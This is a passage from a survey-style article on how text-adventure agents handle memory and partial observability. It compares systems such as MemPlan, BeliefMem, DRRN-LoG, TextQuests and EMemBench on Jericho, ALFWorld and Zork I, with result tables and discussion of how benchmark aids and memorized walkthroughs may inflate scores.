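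Such a planner needs a description of the whole state. If the agent hasn't found the key, the planner has no location for it and can't plan to pick it up. MemPlan therefore puts missing objects in an imaginary place and gives the planner an extra action for assuming that an object is in a particular room. The planner can then produce a complete plan based on a guess. The agent carries out only the first command, reads the result and plans again.

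Two kinds of memory guide the guesses. Supported facts, which come from observations and successful commands, determine how much each guess costs. A language-processing network compares the goal and the missing object with what the agent knows about each candidate room, and scales the results so that the best candidate gets 1 and the worst 0. The cost is

1 + 10 × max(0, 0.5 − score)

so a guess with a score of 0.5 or more costs 1, one with a score of 0.2 costs 4, and the worst costs 6. The planner favours cheap plans, so it tends to try the likelier rooms first. Refuted facts record guesses that failed, and the planner may not make those guesses again. In the belief update from the four-room example, this corresponds to multiplying an empty room's probability by zero.

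Song and Hoehndorf removed parts of the system in turn and ran each version three times on seven TextWorld games:

| Version | Normalized score | Steps | Repeated checks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MemPlan | 1.00 | 31 | 0 |
| All guesses cost the same | 1.00 | 38 | 1 |
| No refuted facts | 0.64 | 60 | 12 |
| No stand-ins for missing objects | 0.27 | – | 0 |
| No trained translation from text to facts | 0.55 | 60 | 3 |

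Without refuted facts, the agent kept searching places it had already searched. Ranking the guesses saved only seven steps, so in these games knowing where not to look was much more useful than guessing well. Without stand-ins for missing objects, the planner reached a dead end in every run.

The perfect score warrants some caution because six of the seven games come from the two families of games used to train the translator. The paper also prints a sample planning file from step 5 of a Treasure Hunt run. The file already lists twelve connected rooms and the contents of containers that are still locked, more than an agent could normally see in five commands. If the agent had information from outside the episode, these results are weaker evidence of how well it remembers what it has read.

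MemPlan also completed all 134 tasks in a test on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks such as putting a clean object in a particular place. It took 6.9 steps on average. GPT-5.1, prompted to reason in writing before each command, completed 98.5% in an average of 10.9 steps without a planner, but it processed about three times as much text as MemPlan. The difference in completion rates was larger in Robotouille, a kitchen simulation, when actions took time to have their effect. MemPlan completed 41.3% of those tasks and GPT-5.1 completed 24.7%.

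To get these savings during play, someone must first supply correct rules for each type of game. Fine-tuning the translator also took about 500 GPU hours. For a game like Zork I, whose puzzles often depend on discovering an unexpected rule, writing these rules would mean solving much of the game first.

Something the agent has ruled out can also become true later. If the thief in Zork I drops the lantern in a room the agent has already searched, the agent may wrongly exclude that room. Song and Hoehndorf warn that a misreading by the translator may likewise lead the agent to rule out the right room for good. They suggest lowering a doubtful candidate's priority instead of excluding it.

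### Keeping several conclusions

*Belief Memory*, by Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), applies a similar idea to stored knowledge in general. They argue that most memories for language-model agents record a single conclusion from each observation, and that a wrong conclusion can then keep the agent from finding evidence against it. For example, an agent that has recorded a tool as broken stops using it and never discovers that it works.

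Their system, BeliefMem, stores several candidate conclusions, each with its own weight. A language model reads each new observation and estimates how strongly it supports a candidate. If the old weight is p and the strength of the new evidence is Δ, the new weight is

1 − (1 − p) × (1 − Δ)

up to a maximum of 0.99. A candidate with a weight of 0.7 that receives evidence of strength 0.5 rises to 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. If the observation supports a competing candidate instead, the weight falls to 0.25. When the agent looks something up, it sees the candidates together with their weights.

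BeliefMem completed 59.88% of the tasks on ALFWorld. Its success rate fell to 28.71% when it kept only the most likely conclusion about each subject, and to 51.77% when it kept all the candidates but their weights were hidden. Keeping the alternatives therefore accounts for about three quarters of the 31-point difference, and the weights account for the rest.

The fall to 28.71% probably overstates the value of keeping alternatives. Liao and colleagues also tested existing systems that they describe as storing single conclusions. The best of these, ReadAgent, completed 54.03%, while an agent with no memory completed 22.35%. The reduced BeliefMem is therefore a poor example of a system that stores single conclusions, perhaps because its other parts were designed to work with several.

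The experiment also tests a different use of memory from the one in the lantern example. During each task, the agent consulted a memory built beforehand from 1,500 expert play-throughs. This memory held knowledge from other games, not a record of where things were in the current one.

If an agent used BeliefMem to track the lantern, the result would differ from a true belief state in two ways. First, the formula treats every observation as new evidence. If the agent reads the same room description four times and the model rates it at 0.7 each time, the weight climbs from 0.7 to 0.99, although the later readings may have added nothing. Second, BeliefMem makes old entries less likely to come up in a search but does not change their weights over time. A true belief update also uses the transition function T to allow for changes since the last observation. With the thief at large, the probability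 that the lantern is still on the grass should fall a little with every turn the agent spends elsewhere, but BeliefMem would keep the original weight even after fifty turns.

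## What knowing the true state is worth

The agents that retrieved passages or built graphs rarely beat memoryless agents by much on Jericho games. Either their memories were poor, or even a good memory would have helped little. An experimenter can test this by giving the agent the hidden information directly. If the score hardly rises, a better memory would probably not have raised it much either.

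*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of "memory-improvable" test problems, meaning that an agent with more information about the state does better than one with less, other things being roughly equal. One of them is the game *Battleship*, in which the player fires at the squares of a grid to sink hidden ships. With the least information, the agent learns only whether its last shot hit. With a "perfect memory", it sees a grid of all its earlier hits and misses. With the full state, it also sees the ships, so its score is a ceiling that an agent with a good memory often can't reach.

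A small gap is harder to interpret than a large one. Tao and colleagues warn that it may mean the hidden information matters little, or that something else is limiting the agent, such as the way it represents its input. In several simulated walking tasks, recurrent agents that saw only part of the state outperformed non-recurrent agents that saw all of it. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) therefore distinguishes the "observability gap", the loss from having to infer the state, from "memory bias", the effect of memory on performance for reasons unrelated to partial observability.

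### What Jericho's aids give away

Agents trained on Jericho usually get some hidden information already. DRRN sees the results of "look" and "inventory" without using a turn, whereas a human player in Zork I uses a turn for each, and the troll may attack during that turn. Jain, Fedus and colleagues (2019) point out in *Algorithmic Improvements for Deep Reinforcement Learning applied to Interactive Fiction* that such commands can have negative consequences in Zork.

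The list of valid actions reveals more because Jericho checks each command against the object tree, so the list depends on the hidden state and not on the text. Yao and colleagues note that if "unlock box" is on the list, the agent knows there is a locked box.

The list can probably also distinguish rooms with identical text. Walking through an exit moves the player to another place in the object tree, so every working exit should appear on the list. Two maze rooms with exits in different directions would then have different lists. This is an inference from the detection procedure, not a measured result.

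A Zork I transcript from Gu and colleagues includes a case where the list of available actions could make up for a lack of memory. Their agent, carrying only the lantern, reads exactly the same texts in two consecutive maze rooms. It goes west from the first and southeast from the second, and reaches the cyclops. DRRN would compute the same Q-value for a given action in both rooms. But suppose that only the second room has a southeast exit, and that DRRN has learned to value "southeast" most for this text and "west" next. It would usually go west in the first room, where "southeast" is not on the list, and southeast in the second, and so get through without remembering anything.

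The barred trap door is similar. The message that the door has been barred appears only once, as the agent goes down, but "up" should stay off the list afterwards, so DRRN would not waste turns on it.

The list doesn't help in the kitchen, because both exits work wherever the lantern is. It also doesn't warn a player who is about to go down into the dark, because "down" changes the state with or without a lantern.

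The list can also reveal the answer to a puzzle. In the transcript, the agent types "odysse", a shortened form of Odysseus, and the cyclops flees on hearing the name of his father's enemy. The agent then goes upstairs and gains 25 points. A human player has to think of the name, but an agent with the list can find it by trying the listed commands.

Jericho's list, which Microsoft describes as a "best-guess list", is not always complete. *Multi-Stage Episodic Control for Strategic Exploration in Text Games* (2022), which tests an agent called XTX on twelve Jericho games, reports that some lists lacked commands the agent needed to make progress. The researchers added these commands from walkthroughs.

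Saving and loading can replace some exploration. An agent can save the game, walk through an exit, read the name of the next room and restore the save. It then knows where the exit leads without having used a turn, and it can repeat the check whenever it needs to instead of remembering the result. The object tree provides even more information. Microsoft Research presents it as a list of the locations, objects and characters that agents would otherwise need ways to remember.

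### The score as a summary of progress

The game's score is visible to the agent and summarizes part of the history. Guo and colleagues mention that some earlier agents took the score as an extra input. Jain and colleagues gave it a larger role by having the agent learn separate Q-values for different scores.

In their agent, one network encodes the latest text and passes the result to one of five LSTMs, each with its own output layers. The total score so far determines which LSTM the agent uses. The assignment cycles through the five LSTMs, so the sixth possible score uses the same one as the first.

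Learning separate values for each score can correct the error with clues that give points only once. In the earlier example, the agent came to value a 10-point clue at 20 points. With separate values, it values reading the clue at 10 before it receives the points. Afterwards its score is 10 higher, so it uses another network, in which reading the clue is worth 0.

Jain and colleagues tested the method on SaladWorld, a series of seven TextWorld games of increasing size. The smallest has 4 rooms and 8 possible commands, and the largest has 12 rooms and 295 commands. In the smallest, the agent earns 10 points for first entering the vegetable market and 5 for putting the lettuce on the kitchen counter. Their baseline was a recurrent agent, based on the one Yuan and colleagues built for Coin Collector, that uses the same LSTM whatever the score.

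When the agents knew which actions were valid, the baseline did well up to the third level and much worse after that. Beyond the fourth level, every agent did badly. When the agents had to choose from all commands, the agent with separate networks learned to solve the first two levels and the baseline didn't. The baseline could in principle have tracked its progress in its memory vector, but Jain and colleagues conclude that it may be unreasonable to expect an agent with many possible actions to learn to do this without help. Their agent also had five recurrent networks to the baseline's one, so some of the improvement may have come from its size.

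Two agents without memory did poorly once a game had several subtasks. One treated the latest text as the state, and the other added the results of "look" and "inventory". Both stored a separate value for every combination of text and command, so they also couldn't apply what they learned from one text to a similar one.

Different situations can have the same score. On the second level of SaladWorld, the agent earns another 5 points for putting a tomato on the counter. An agent with 15 points has entered the market and delivered either the lettuce or the tomato, but it can't tell which from the score. In Zork I, a score of 35 shows that the player has been in the cellar, but not where the lantern is.

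Jain and colleagues compared their agent on Zork I with AE-DQN, an earlier agent that used "look" and "inventory" to establish the state. Their agent didn't use these commands, yet it reached a comparable score in about half the training steps. None of the agents got past 35 points, where they have to deal with the troll.

### Replacing the text with random codes

The texts DRRN receives identify many states well enough for it to score points, and it may not need to understand them. In the hashed-text experiment by Yao and colleagues, DRRN receives random codes instead, so it can recognize a text it has seen before but can't tell that two texts are similar. In the location-only version, the commands stay readable. For five of the twelve games, the table shows the average score over the last 100 episodes, followed by the highest score seen in training, both averaged over three runs.

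| Game (maximum) | Full text | Random codes | Location name only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective (360) | 290 / 337 | 290 / 317 | 86.3 / 350 |
| Pentari (70) | 26.5 / 45 | 51.9 / 60 | 21.7 / 45 |
| Deephome (300) | 57 / 66 | 58 / 67 | 8.5 / 27 |
| Library (30) | 15.7 / 21 | 17 / 21 | 12.8 / 21 |
| Zork I (350) | 39.4 / 53 | 35.5 / 50 | 29 / 46 |

The codes score higher on average than the full text across the twelve games, but most of that lead comes from *Pentari*. Without that game, the average normalized scores are about 20.1% for the codes and 19.6% for the text.

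The random codes prevent the network from merging texts that differ by only a word, but they don't provide any hidden information. They made a large difference only on *Pentari*, which suggests that such merging wasn't DRRN's main problem. However, the codes also remove the similarity between texts, which may have offset some of the benefit.

The location-only agent is better evidence of how much the valid actions reveal. On *Detective* it reached 350 out of 360 points, more than the agent with the full text ever scored, although it couldn't do so reliably. Readable commands may also have helped. Yao and colleagues note that a command such as "pick gold" often seems good regardless of the state.

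The experiment shows that DRRN can score as well as it does without understanding the text. But DRRN trained and played on the same game, so it could memorize which commands earned points there, and the result doesn't show that understanding is useless. Yao and colleagues also tried a version of DRRN with an extra training task called inverse dynamics, in which the network predicts the agent's command from the texts before and after it. The agent gets a bonus for going where the network predicts the command poorly. Over three runs on Zork I, this version's highest scores were 54, 94 and 113, while no run of the other versions scored above 55.

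They then reused the text encoders from *Zork I* in *Zork III*, training only the rest of the network. After 10,000 steps, the agent with the inverse-dynamics encoder scored about 1 point out of 7. Agents trained on *Zork III* from the start had reached only about 0.4 after 100,000 steps. The ordinary DRRN encoder did worse than random codes, which scored about 0.3. A text encoder trained on one game can therefore help in a related game, but DRRN's usual training didn't produce one that helped.

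Yao and colleagues recommend testing agents without the list of valid actions and on games they haven't seen. The list leaves so few commands at each step that an agent can memorize their values.

### Adding a code for the map

Gu and colleagues used random codes to give DRRN a memory. Their agent, DRRN-LoG (short for "location graph"), keeps DRRN's text encoders and adds two codes. At each step it does the following:

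1. It saves the game, tries every direction, notes the name of each room it reaches, and restores the save each time.
2. It uses the resulting list of directions and room names to identify its current location.
3. It stores the latest description of this location, replacing any earlier one.
4. It converts the list from step 2 into one random vector and the whole collection of descriptions into another, and joins both to the vectors for the current text.

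The second vector can distinguish the two identical kitchens. In one play, the stored description of the Living Room includes the lantern. In the other, the lantern is in the description of the grass behind the house. Because the stored descriptions differ, the vector differs too, and the network can learn to go west in the first case and east in the second.

Trying the exits helps the agent distinguish rooms with the same name. In the transcript, the second of the two identical maze rooms has the Cyclops Room to the southeast, so its list of exits and destinations differs from the first room's. But if two rooms have exits in the same directions, all leading to places called "Maze", the agent identifies them as the same location, and each visit to one overwrites the stored description of the other. Searching two steps ahead would distinguish more rooms but take many more trial moves.

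Gu and colleagues chose six Jericho games in which MPRC-DQN or KG-A2C had done particularly well, because partial observability seemed more likely to be a problem in these games. They ran their agent three times on each game, with 100-step episodes. They also tested a version that replaced their codes with Jericho's own code for the true state, and tried both versions without the text encoders. The walkthrough lengths come from Hausknecht and colleagues.

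| Game (maximum) | Walkthrough steps | DRRN | DRRN-LoG | True-state code | DRRN-LoG without text | MPRC-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zork I (350) | 400 | 39.4 | 51.2 | 53.6 | 4.13 | 38.3 |
| Zork III (7) | 273 | 0.4 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 0.85 | 3.0 |
| Pentari (70) | 34 | 26.5 | 44.4 | 46.1 | 20.3 | 44.4 |
| Detective (360) | 51 | 290 | 288.8 | 289.9 | 281.3 | 317.7 |
| Ludicorp (150) | 364 | 12.7 | 16.7 | 15.9 | 10.15 | 10.9 |
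| Inhumane (90) | 123 | 21.1 | 25.7 | 24.1 | 1.9 | 29.8 |
| Average normalized score | – | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.41 |

(MPRC-DQN's score on Zork III is lower than in its own paper because Gu and colleagues ran it again after the game's version changed.)

DRRN-LoG's average is 29% higher than DRRN's, but memory accounts for only part of the difference. More than half of the gain comes from *Pentari*, where DRRN with random codes for its texts and no memory scored 51.9. DRRN-LoG also adds the inverse-dynamics task and an attention layer that compares each word of the text with the command. DRRN with only the inverse-dynamics task added averaged 0.30 on these games.

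Gu and colleagues tested the agent on Zork I with one part removed at a time. Removing inverse dynamics or attention lowered the score. Removing the code for the current location lowered it much more than removing the stored descriptions, but only the stored descriptions are a memory of past turns. The agent works out its location at every step by trying the exits without using turns, which a human player could not do.

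### The agent with the true state

The true-state code raised the average only from 0.36 to 0.37. Gu and colleagues conclude that their approximation is nearly perfect for this kind of agent, and that handling partial observability in these games may not require advanced language processing. MPRC-DQN still averaged higher, at 0.41, without the true state, mainly because of its results on Zork III. Gu and colleagues suggest that its language processing helps with difficulties other than partial observability. This fits the earlier comparison, in which most of MPRC-DQN's lead over DRRN came from reading the current text better.

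In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the agent's way of identifying rooms and storing descriptions with the true number of the current room. This version also averaged 0.36. They take the similar scores as a sign that their codes capture more than the player's location. The codes do contain more, but if the extra information had helped the agent, it should have averaged higher with the codes than with the room number alone.

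Removing the text encoders had a much larger effect. DRRN-LoG fell to 0.21 and the version with the true-state code to 0.22, both below the 0.28 of ordinary DRRN, which has no memory. With the true-state code and no text, the agent can distinguish the game's states but can't tell which are alike, so it has to learn about each one separately.

DRRN with random codes for its texts averaged 0.34 on the same games. It encodes the inventory, the room description and the game's reply separately, so two states with the same inventory still share part of their representation. A single code for the whole state removes this similarity.

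The true-state code may also omit part of the hidden state. Jericho's reference page describes a function that computes such a code from the object tree, after disconnecting "noisy" objects such as the thief in Zork I. If Gu and colleagues used this function, their code left out the thief's location and any variable stored outside the tree, such as the number of matches left.

### Early obstacles and short episodes

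With three runs per game, a difference as small as 0.36 versus 0.37 means little. For example, Yao and colleagues ran the same agent three times on Zork I and saw highest scores of 54, 94 and 113. But noise alone doesn't explain why the true state helped so little on games chosen for their partial observability.

The 100-step episode limit is probably part of the reason. Only *Detective* and *Pentari* have walkthroughs that fit within it. In *Zork I*, an agent never reaches a puzzle on step 300 that depends on text it read on step 50, so even remembering that text perfectly could not raise its score.

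An obstacle early in the game can hide the value of memory in the same way. Suppose a game has ten puzzles in a fixed order, each worth 10 points, and the agent stops at the first one it fails. It always solves the first three from the current text. The fourth is a fight. Each of the last six depends on a fact from earlier in the game, so an agent with a perfect memory always solves it and an agent without one guesses correctly half the time. The expected scores are:

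| | Wins the fight 10% of the time | Always wins the fight |
|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 32 | 50 |
| With perfect memory | 37 | 100 |

Perfect memory raises the weak fighter's score by 5 points and the strong fighter's by 50, although both face the same puzzles. An experimenter who tested only the weak fighter would conclude that memory hardly matters in this game.

Zork I may work in a similar way. Jain and colleagues' agents all stopped at the troll. DRRN-LoG sometimes got further, but its average score of 51.2 is still less than a sixth of the maximum. Gu and colleagues limit their conclusion to agents that average less than half of the maximum score. XTX averages 56% on its twelve games, although they are a different set, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Giving stronger agents the true state could still produce a different result.

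The result may also depend on the form in which the agent receives the true state. Adhikari and colleagues gave one version of GATA the true graph of each cooking game, showing every object's location and condition. Moving a carrot changes only a few links in the graph, so the network can reuse what it has learned about the rest. This version scored significantly higher than the agents that had to build their own graphs. The test games were new to the agents, so they could not have memorized the map and the recipe during training. But an agent given the true graph also avoids mistakes in turning text into facts, so the gap reflects more than the value of the hidden information.

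Hiding part of the state can also lead to failed attempts and extra model calls that a score may not reflect. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on 100 nine-room maps based on Coin Collector, with and without the connections between rooms. With the full map, a model got one attempt. Without it, the model could try again after a failure, up to one attempt more than the number of hidden connections. Models that guessed the missing connections and planned all the way to the coin made many failed attempts. Models that planned using only what they had seen rarely failed, but they needed many calls because they had to replan after each discovery.

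Huang and colleagues then gave the guessing models partial information in the form of statistics, such as that one room was directly east of another in 86% of the maps. With these statistics, the guessing models needed about 40% fewer calls than the cautious ones, which didn't receive them. But the guessing models treated the statistics almost as facts. All the statistics were accurate, so the experiment didn't measure how much this habit would hurt their performance if some were wrong.

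## Language models that read the whole transcript

The agents that received the true state had trained on a single game and usually got stuck early in it. A language model has general knowledge from its training text, and it can take the whole game so far as input. At each step, a program gives the model the instructions, every text the game has printed and every command the model has typed. The model writes the next command, and the program adds it and the game's reply to the transcript. The model's weights do not change during the game.

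The transcript has to fit in the context window, the amount of text the model can read at once. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

A language model that reads the full transcript receives different inputs for the two kitchens in the lantern example, because only one transcript includes the command "drop lantern", which left the lantern on the grass behind the house. The transcript contains everything from the game so far that even a perfect player could use. Facts that the text hasn't revealed, such as the thief's current location, remain uncertain.

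No single line of the transcript gives the lantern's location, because Zork I prints only "Dropped." when a player drops something. The model has to find the last time it dropped the lantern, look further back for the name of the room it was in, and check that it hasn't picked the lantern up since. It has to repeat this each time it needs the location, whereas a knowledge graph stores the location as one fact.

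A full transcript can also lead to what Gu and colleagues called over-extraction, because the transcript changes with the order in which the player picked things up. But a language model can apply general knowledge that this order rarely matters.

### TextQuests

In *TextQuests*, Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested this design on 25 Infocom games, including the three *Zork* games and *Wishbringer*. They ran the games through Jericho but allowed no maps, notepads or other tools, because these make it hard to tell how much of a result comes from the model. They were reacting to demonstrations in which Claude and Gemini played *Pokémon* using summaries and pathfinding programs.

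Each game lasted up to 500 steps. At every step the model wrote a brief explanation and one command, and both were added to the transcript, which also contained all of the game's text. The transcript left out the longer reasoning that some models produce before they answer, so if a model didn't include a plan in its brief explanation, it could no longer see that plan at the next step.

For the six models with published token counts, the longest single input in the runs without hints was between 78,000 and 140,000 tokens. The model takes in the whole transcript at every step, so doubling a game's length roughly quadruples the total input. OpenAI's o3 took in 471 million tokens over the 25 games, or about 38,000 per step. The runs were affordable because the software can reuse its work on text it has already processed, which made up about 95% of o3's input.

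Phan and colleagues marked checkpoints that a player must pass to finish each game. A model's progress is the highest percentage of checkpoints it reached at any time, averaged over the games. The researchers did not use the games' own scores because designers often awarded points for exploring rather than for advancing the story.

Each model played once without hints and once with the complete text of InvisiClues, Infocom's official hint booklets, in its input. The booklets give several hints per puzzle, from vague to explicit. For the dam's control panel in Zork I, for example, a reader first learns that the bolt turns, then that the player needs the wrench, and then that the panel has to be active.

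| Model | Progress without hints | Progress with hints | Games finished with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 4 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2% | 61.4% | 3 |
| o3 | 30.9% | 60.4% | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.9% | 42.1% | 1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.8% | 7.7% | 0 |

No model finished a game without hints.

The models had their full transcripts both with and without hints, so missing text can't explain why GPT-5 scored 32 points higher with hints. Without them, it probably often couldn't work out how to solve a puzzle. The hint booklets also made the input longer, which should have lowered the scores if length were the main problem. However, a hint can replace a clue that appeared 200 steps earlier and that the model failed to use. Some of the gain may come from the model not having to search its transcript.

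Phan and colleagues let five of the models continue from 500 to 800 steps and describe the extra progress as minimal. GPT-5 rose from 37.8% to 41.2% without hints and from 70.0% to 74.7% with them. These small gains don't clearly show a ceiling, because the extension was only about two-thirds of a doubling. In a test on other text adventures, Entropic Thoughts' *Updated LLM Benchmark (Gemini 3 Flash)* found that the model's achievements grew with the logarithm of the number of turns, so each doubling added about the same amount. If GPT-5 followed the same pattern, it would gain about 5 percentage points per doubling without hints.

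The newest model in the table dates from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. The Center for AI Safety, whose researchers built TextQuests, now includes text adventures among the five tests in its index of text abilities. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* put Gemini 3 Pro at the top of that index. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra won a full game of NetHack in September 2026 after 37,140 game turns, though its agent kept its memory in files instead of one long conversation.

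Models have also scored close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that are abstract puzzles, not text adventures. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% in November 2026. None of these sources includes a current score for the Infocom games, but today's models could very likely score higher than 37.8% on them.

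### Errors about events in the transcript

In Zork I, models that had dropped a matchbook in the Atlantis Room later wrote that they had left it in the Studio. They made this mistake even though, unlike DRRN, they had the drop in their input. The Studio is a plausible wrong answer because players put things down there to be light enough to climb its chimney. The models may have guessed a likely room or confused two drops, but one example isn't enough to tell which.

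In *Wishbringer*, most models climbed a cliff and then struggled to get down, although they only had to reverse their own route. If the way up is "up, east, up", the way down is "down, west, down". The model has to find all of its moves, reverse their order and replace each with its opposite, and one mistake can ruin the route. If it handles each move correctly 95% of the time, it gets an eight-move route right only about 66% of the time.

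Phan and colleagues also saw models get stuck in loops, or write that they had picked up an item when they hadn't. The transcript may encourage such errors because it includes the model's explanations as well as the game's replies, so a plan to take an item stays in it even if the command failed.

The save system is another source of confusion. TextQuests saves the game at every step, and the model can return to any earlier step with a "restore" command. If it drops the lantern at step 40 and then goes back to step 30, the transcript still contains the drop, but the player is holding the lantern again. To track the lantern, the model has to ignore the steps it has undone. Restoring was still useful because it let a model try a risky idea or recover from a death. It improved the progress of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 by more than 10%.

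As the transcripts grew, the models also became more likely to repeat old actions instead of forming new plans, possibly because language models learn by predicting how a text continues. After a dozen failed attempts to open a door, another attempt is a likely continuation. If so, a longer history could harm play even if the model can find every fact in it. TextQuests can't settle this because every run kept the complete transcript, so there are no runs with a shorter one for comparison.

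### Chatbots playing Zork I

In *Playing With AI* (February 2026), Gerrits tested six chatbot configurations on Zork I: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 with and without extended thinking, ChatGPT 5.2 with standard and extended thinking, and Gemini 3 with thinking. Each could see the whole conversation of the current game. A basic prompt told the model to reply with game commands and little else. A longer one added advice from the game's manual about movement, fighting and the goal of putting treasures in the trophy case.

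Gerrits ran each combination five times, for up to 500 moves. (He gives the total as 40 runs, although six configurations, two prompts and five runs make 60.) A run ended early if the player died or the model replied "I give up".

Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with about 75 of the 350 points, and the overall average was below 10% of the maximum. Neither the manual nor extended thinking made a visible difference, though a small one could easily go unnoticed with five runs per setting. DRRN-LoG had averaged 51.2 points, but only after long training on the game and with a list of valid actions, neither of which the chatbots had. The chatbots also couldn't return to a saved position after a fatal mistake, so their results aren't comparable with those from TextQuests.

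ChatGPT scored lowest and often got stuck in long series of similar commands. All the chatbots opened the mailbox and read the leaflet at the start, but ChatGPT came back several times later and tried to open the mailbox again. Gerrits suggests that such lapses may be related to "lost in the middle", a known weakness in which language models make poor use of information in the middle of a long input. That explanation doesn't fit the mailbox example well, because ChatGPT first opened the mailbox in the first few moves of the transcript.

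In the maze, Claude dropped objects to mark the rooms. Players of *Adventure* solved their maze the same way, though Gerrits doubts that a human player would do it. The chat history can't replace the markers, even though he considers them redundant because the model could use it to retrace its steps. The history lists only the directions the model took, each followed by the same sentence, and according to the manual's advice in the longer prompt, going south may not undo going north.

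In one run, Claude made the mistake of dropping its lantern as a marker. It later entered a dark area with no light, even though the record of the drop was still in its input.

In another run, Claude left its treasures below ground so that it could climb the chimney. It reached the trophy case with nothing to put in it, so it opened the trap door and went down to fetch them. The door crashed shut behind it, as it had earlier in the game, and the message from that first time was still in its transcript. Going back was not unreasonable, since the chimney still offered a way up, but according to Gerrits, Claude didn't then carry other items up the chimney.

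### Questions about the agent's own play

A low game score can come from a hard puzzle or a lost fight as easily as from forgetting. *EMemBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests memory more directly, with questions about the game the agent has just played.

The agent plays a game while a program logs each step, along with facts from the game's hidden state. The program then generates about 80 questions per play from templates and computes the answers from the log. The agent answers the questions using only what it could observe during play and whatever memory it built up. Some questions are about events that never happened, and the correct response is that they have no answer.

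Li and colleagues used 15 Jericho games, including the *Zork* games and *Adventure*, and stopped each play after 200 steps at most. GPT-5.1 answered with the full record of its play in the prompt. For comparison, 11 people played the games themselves and answered the questions twice, first from memory and then with the same kind of record that the model received. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

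| Type of question | What it asks, for example | GPT-5.1 with the record | People with the record | People from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | What the player saw at a given step | 76.7 | 80.6 | 14.1 |
| Multi-hop | The command four steps before a certain event | 35.7 | 59.4 | 9.8 |
| Induction | The longest run of one command | 30.7 | 53.9 | 19.9 |
| Spatial | Which way something lay from the player | 34.5 | 54.9 | 16.5 |
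| Temporal | Which of two events came first | 54.1 | 76.0 | 49.1 |
| Logical | When an item first entered the inventory | 57.6 | 47.4 | 24.2 |
| Adversarial | When the player did something that never happened | 46.9 | 74.3 | 41.8 |
| All questions | | 49.7 | 65.6 | 23.2 |

GPT-5.1 was nearly as good as people at looking up a single fact, but much worse on most questions that combine several. If a multi-hop question took two independent lookups, each as reliable as a single-hop question, people would answer about 65% (0.806²) correctly and GPT-5.1 about 59% (0.767²). People actually scored 59.4%, close to that estimate, but GPT-5.1 scored only 35.7%. The questions vary too much for this to be more than a rough guide, but it suggests that the model had trouble counting steps or joining facts, as well as finding them. Working out where the matchbook is also requires joining facts, since the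 model has to connect "Dropped." with the name of a room several lines earlier.

The comparison with people is inexact because each person and model answered questions about a different playthrough, and people had only 60 seconds per question. With 180 seconds, people's overall accuracy rose from 65.6% to 71.6%.

Li and colleagues examined the agents' errors in both the text games and a visual survival game. The agents often missed the step that a question referred to, or undercounted events spread over many steps. Some confused attempts with results, for example by counting every chop at a tree as wood collected. Models in TextQuests made a similar mistake when they wrote that they had an item they didn't have. Li and colleagues also found cases where the model reached the right value in its explanation but gave a different final answer.

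A system can do well on the adversarial questions without having a good memory. If it fails to retrieve an event, it may respond that the question has no answer, which is correct for events that never happened and wrong for all the others. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 an external memory called Mem0, it got 92.1% of the adversarial questions right but only 43.4% of the single-hop ones. Other memory systems did better, but even with the best, A-MEM, GPT-5.1 scored 49.9%, barely above the 49.7% it reached by reading the full record. A-MEM helped a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, more, raising its score from 44.9% to 51.9%.

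In another test, GPT-4.1 played each game once, and every system answered questions about that playthrough. GPT-5.1, given the full record, answered questions about GPT-4.1's playthroughs better than questions about its own. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that a fixed log favours strong readers, while playing for oneself favours systems that store and organize memories. But GPT-5.1 read a complete record in both cases, so the gap may partly reflect differences in the playthroughs' length or complexity.

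Knowing what happened did not guarantee good play. GPT-5.1's best accuracy, 55.8%, came in a game in which it scored no points. In Zork I it scored 30 points, visited 11 of 107 locations and answered 42% of the questions correctly. (The results for individual games average about 44%, lower than the 49.7% in the main table.) Many of the questions are about details that a player seldom needs, such as the exact text at step 57, so an agent could get most of them wrong and still remember useful facts, such as where it left the lantern.

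### Walkthroughs in the training data

Infocom's games are about forty years old, and complete solutions to them are easy to find. A language model may have read some of these in training and could then choose commands by recalling a solution. In a mostly deterministic game, this can get it far, and it would usually need only the last few steps to keep track of its place in the solution. So even a high score on Zork I would not prove that a model had used information from 300 steps earlier.

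Gerrits can't rule out that the chatbots had seen walkthroughs, but he argues that their low scores suggest little or no effect. The scores make it unlikely that the models could recall a whole solution, but they are weaker evidence against partial recall. The opening of Zork I probably appears in far more texts than the later puzzles do, and getting into the kitchen and then the cellar earns 35 points. A model that had memorized only the opening would get a low score and still owe much of it to its training data. Claude wrote that the maze "has a specific solution", but it then explored without stating one.

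TextQuests offers similar evidence. GPT-5 gained 32 points from a hint booklet and finished no games without hints, which would be unlikely if it had memorized the solutions. Some of its 37.8% may still come from solutions it partly memorized.

EMemBench is less vulnerable to this problem, because no walkthrough contains what a model saw at step 57 of its own play. Li and colleagues warn that future models could still learn the fixed question templates. Knowing a game's map in advance might also help a model answer the spatial questions.

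### Newly written games

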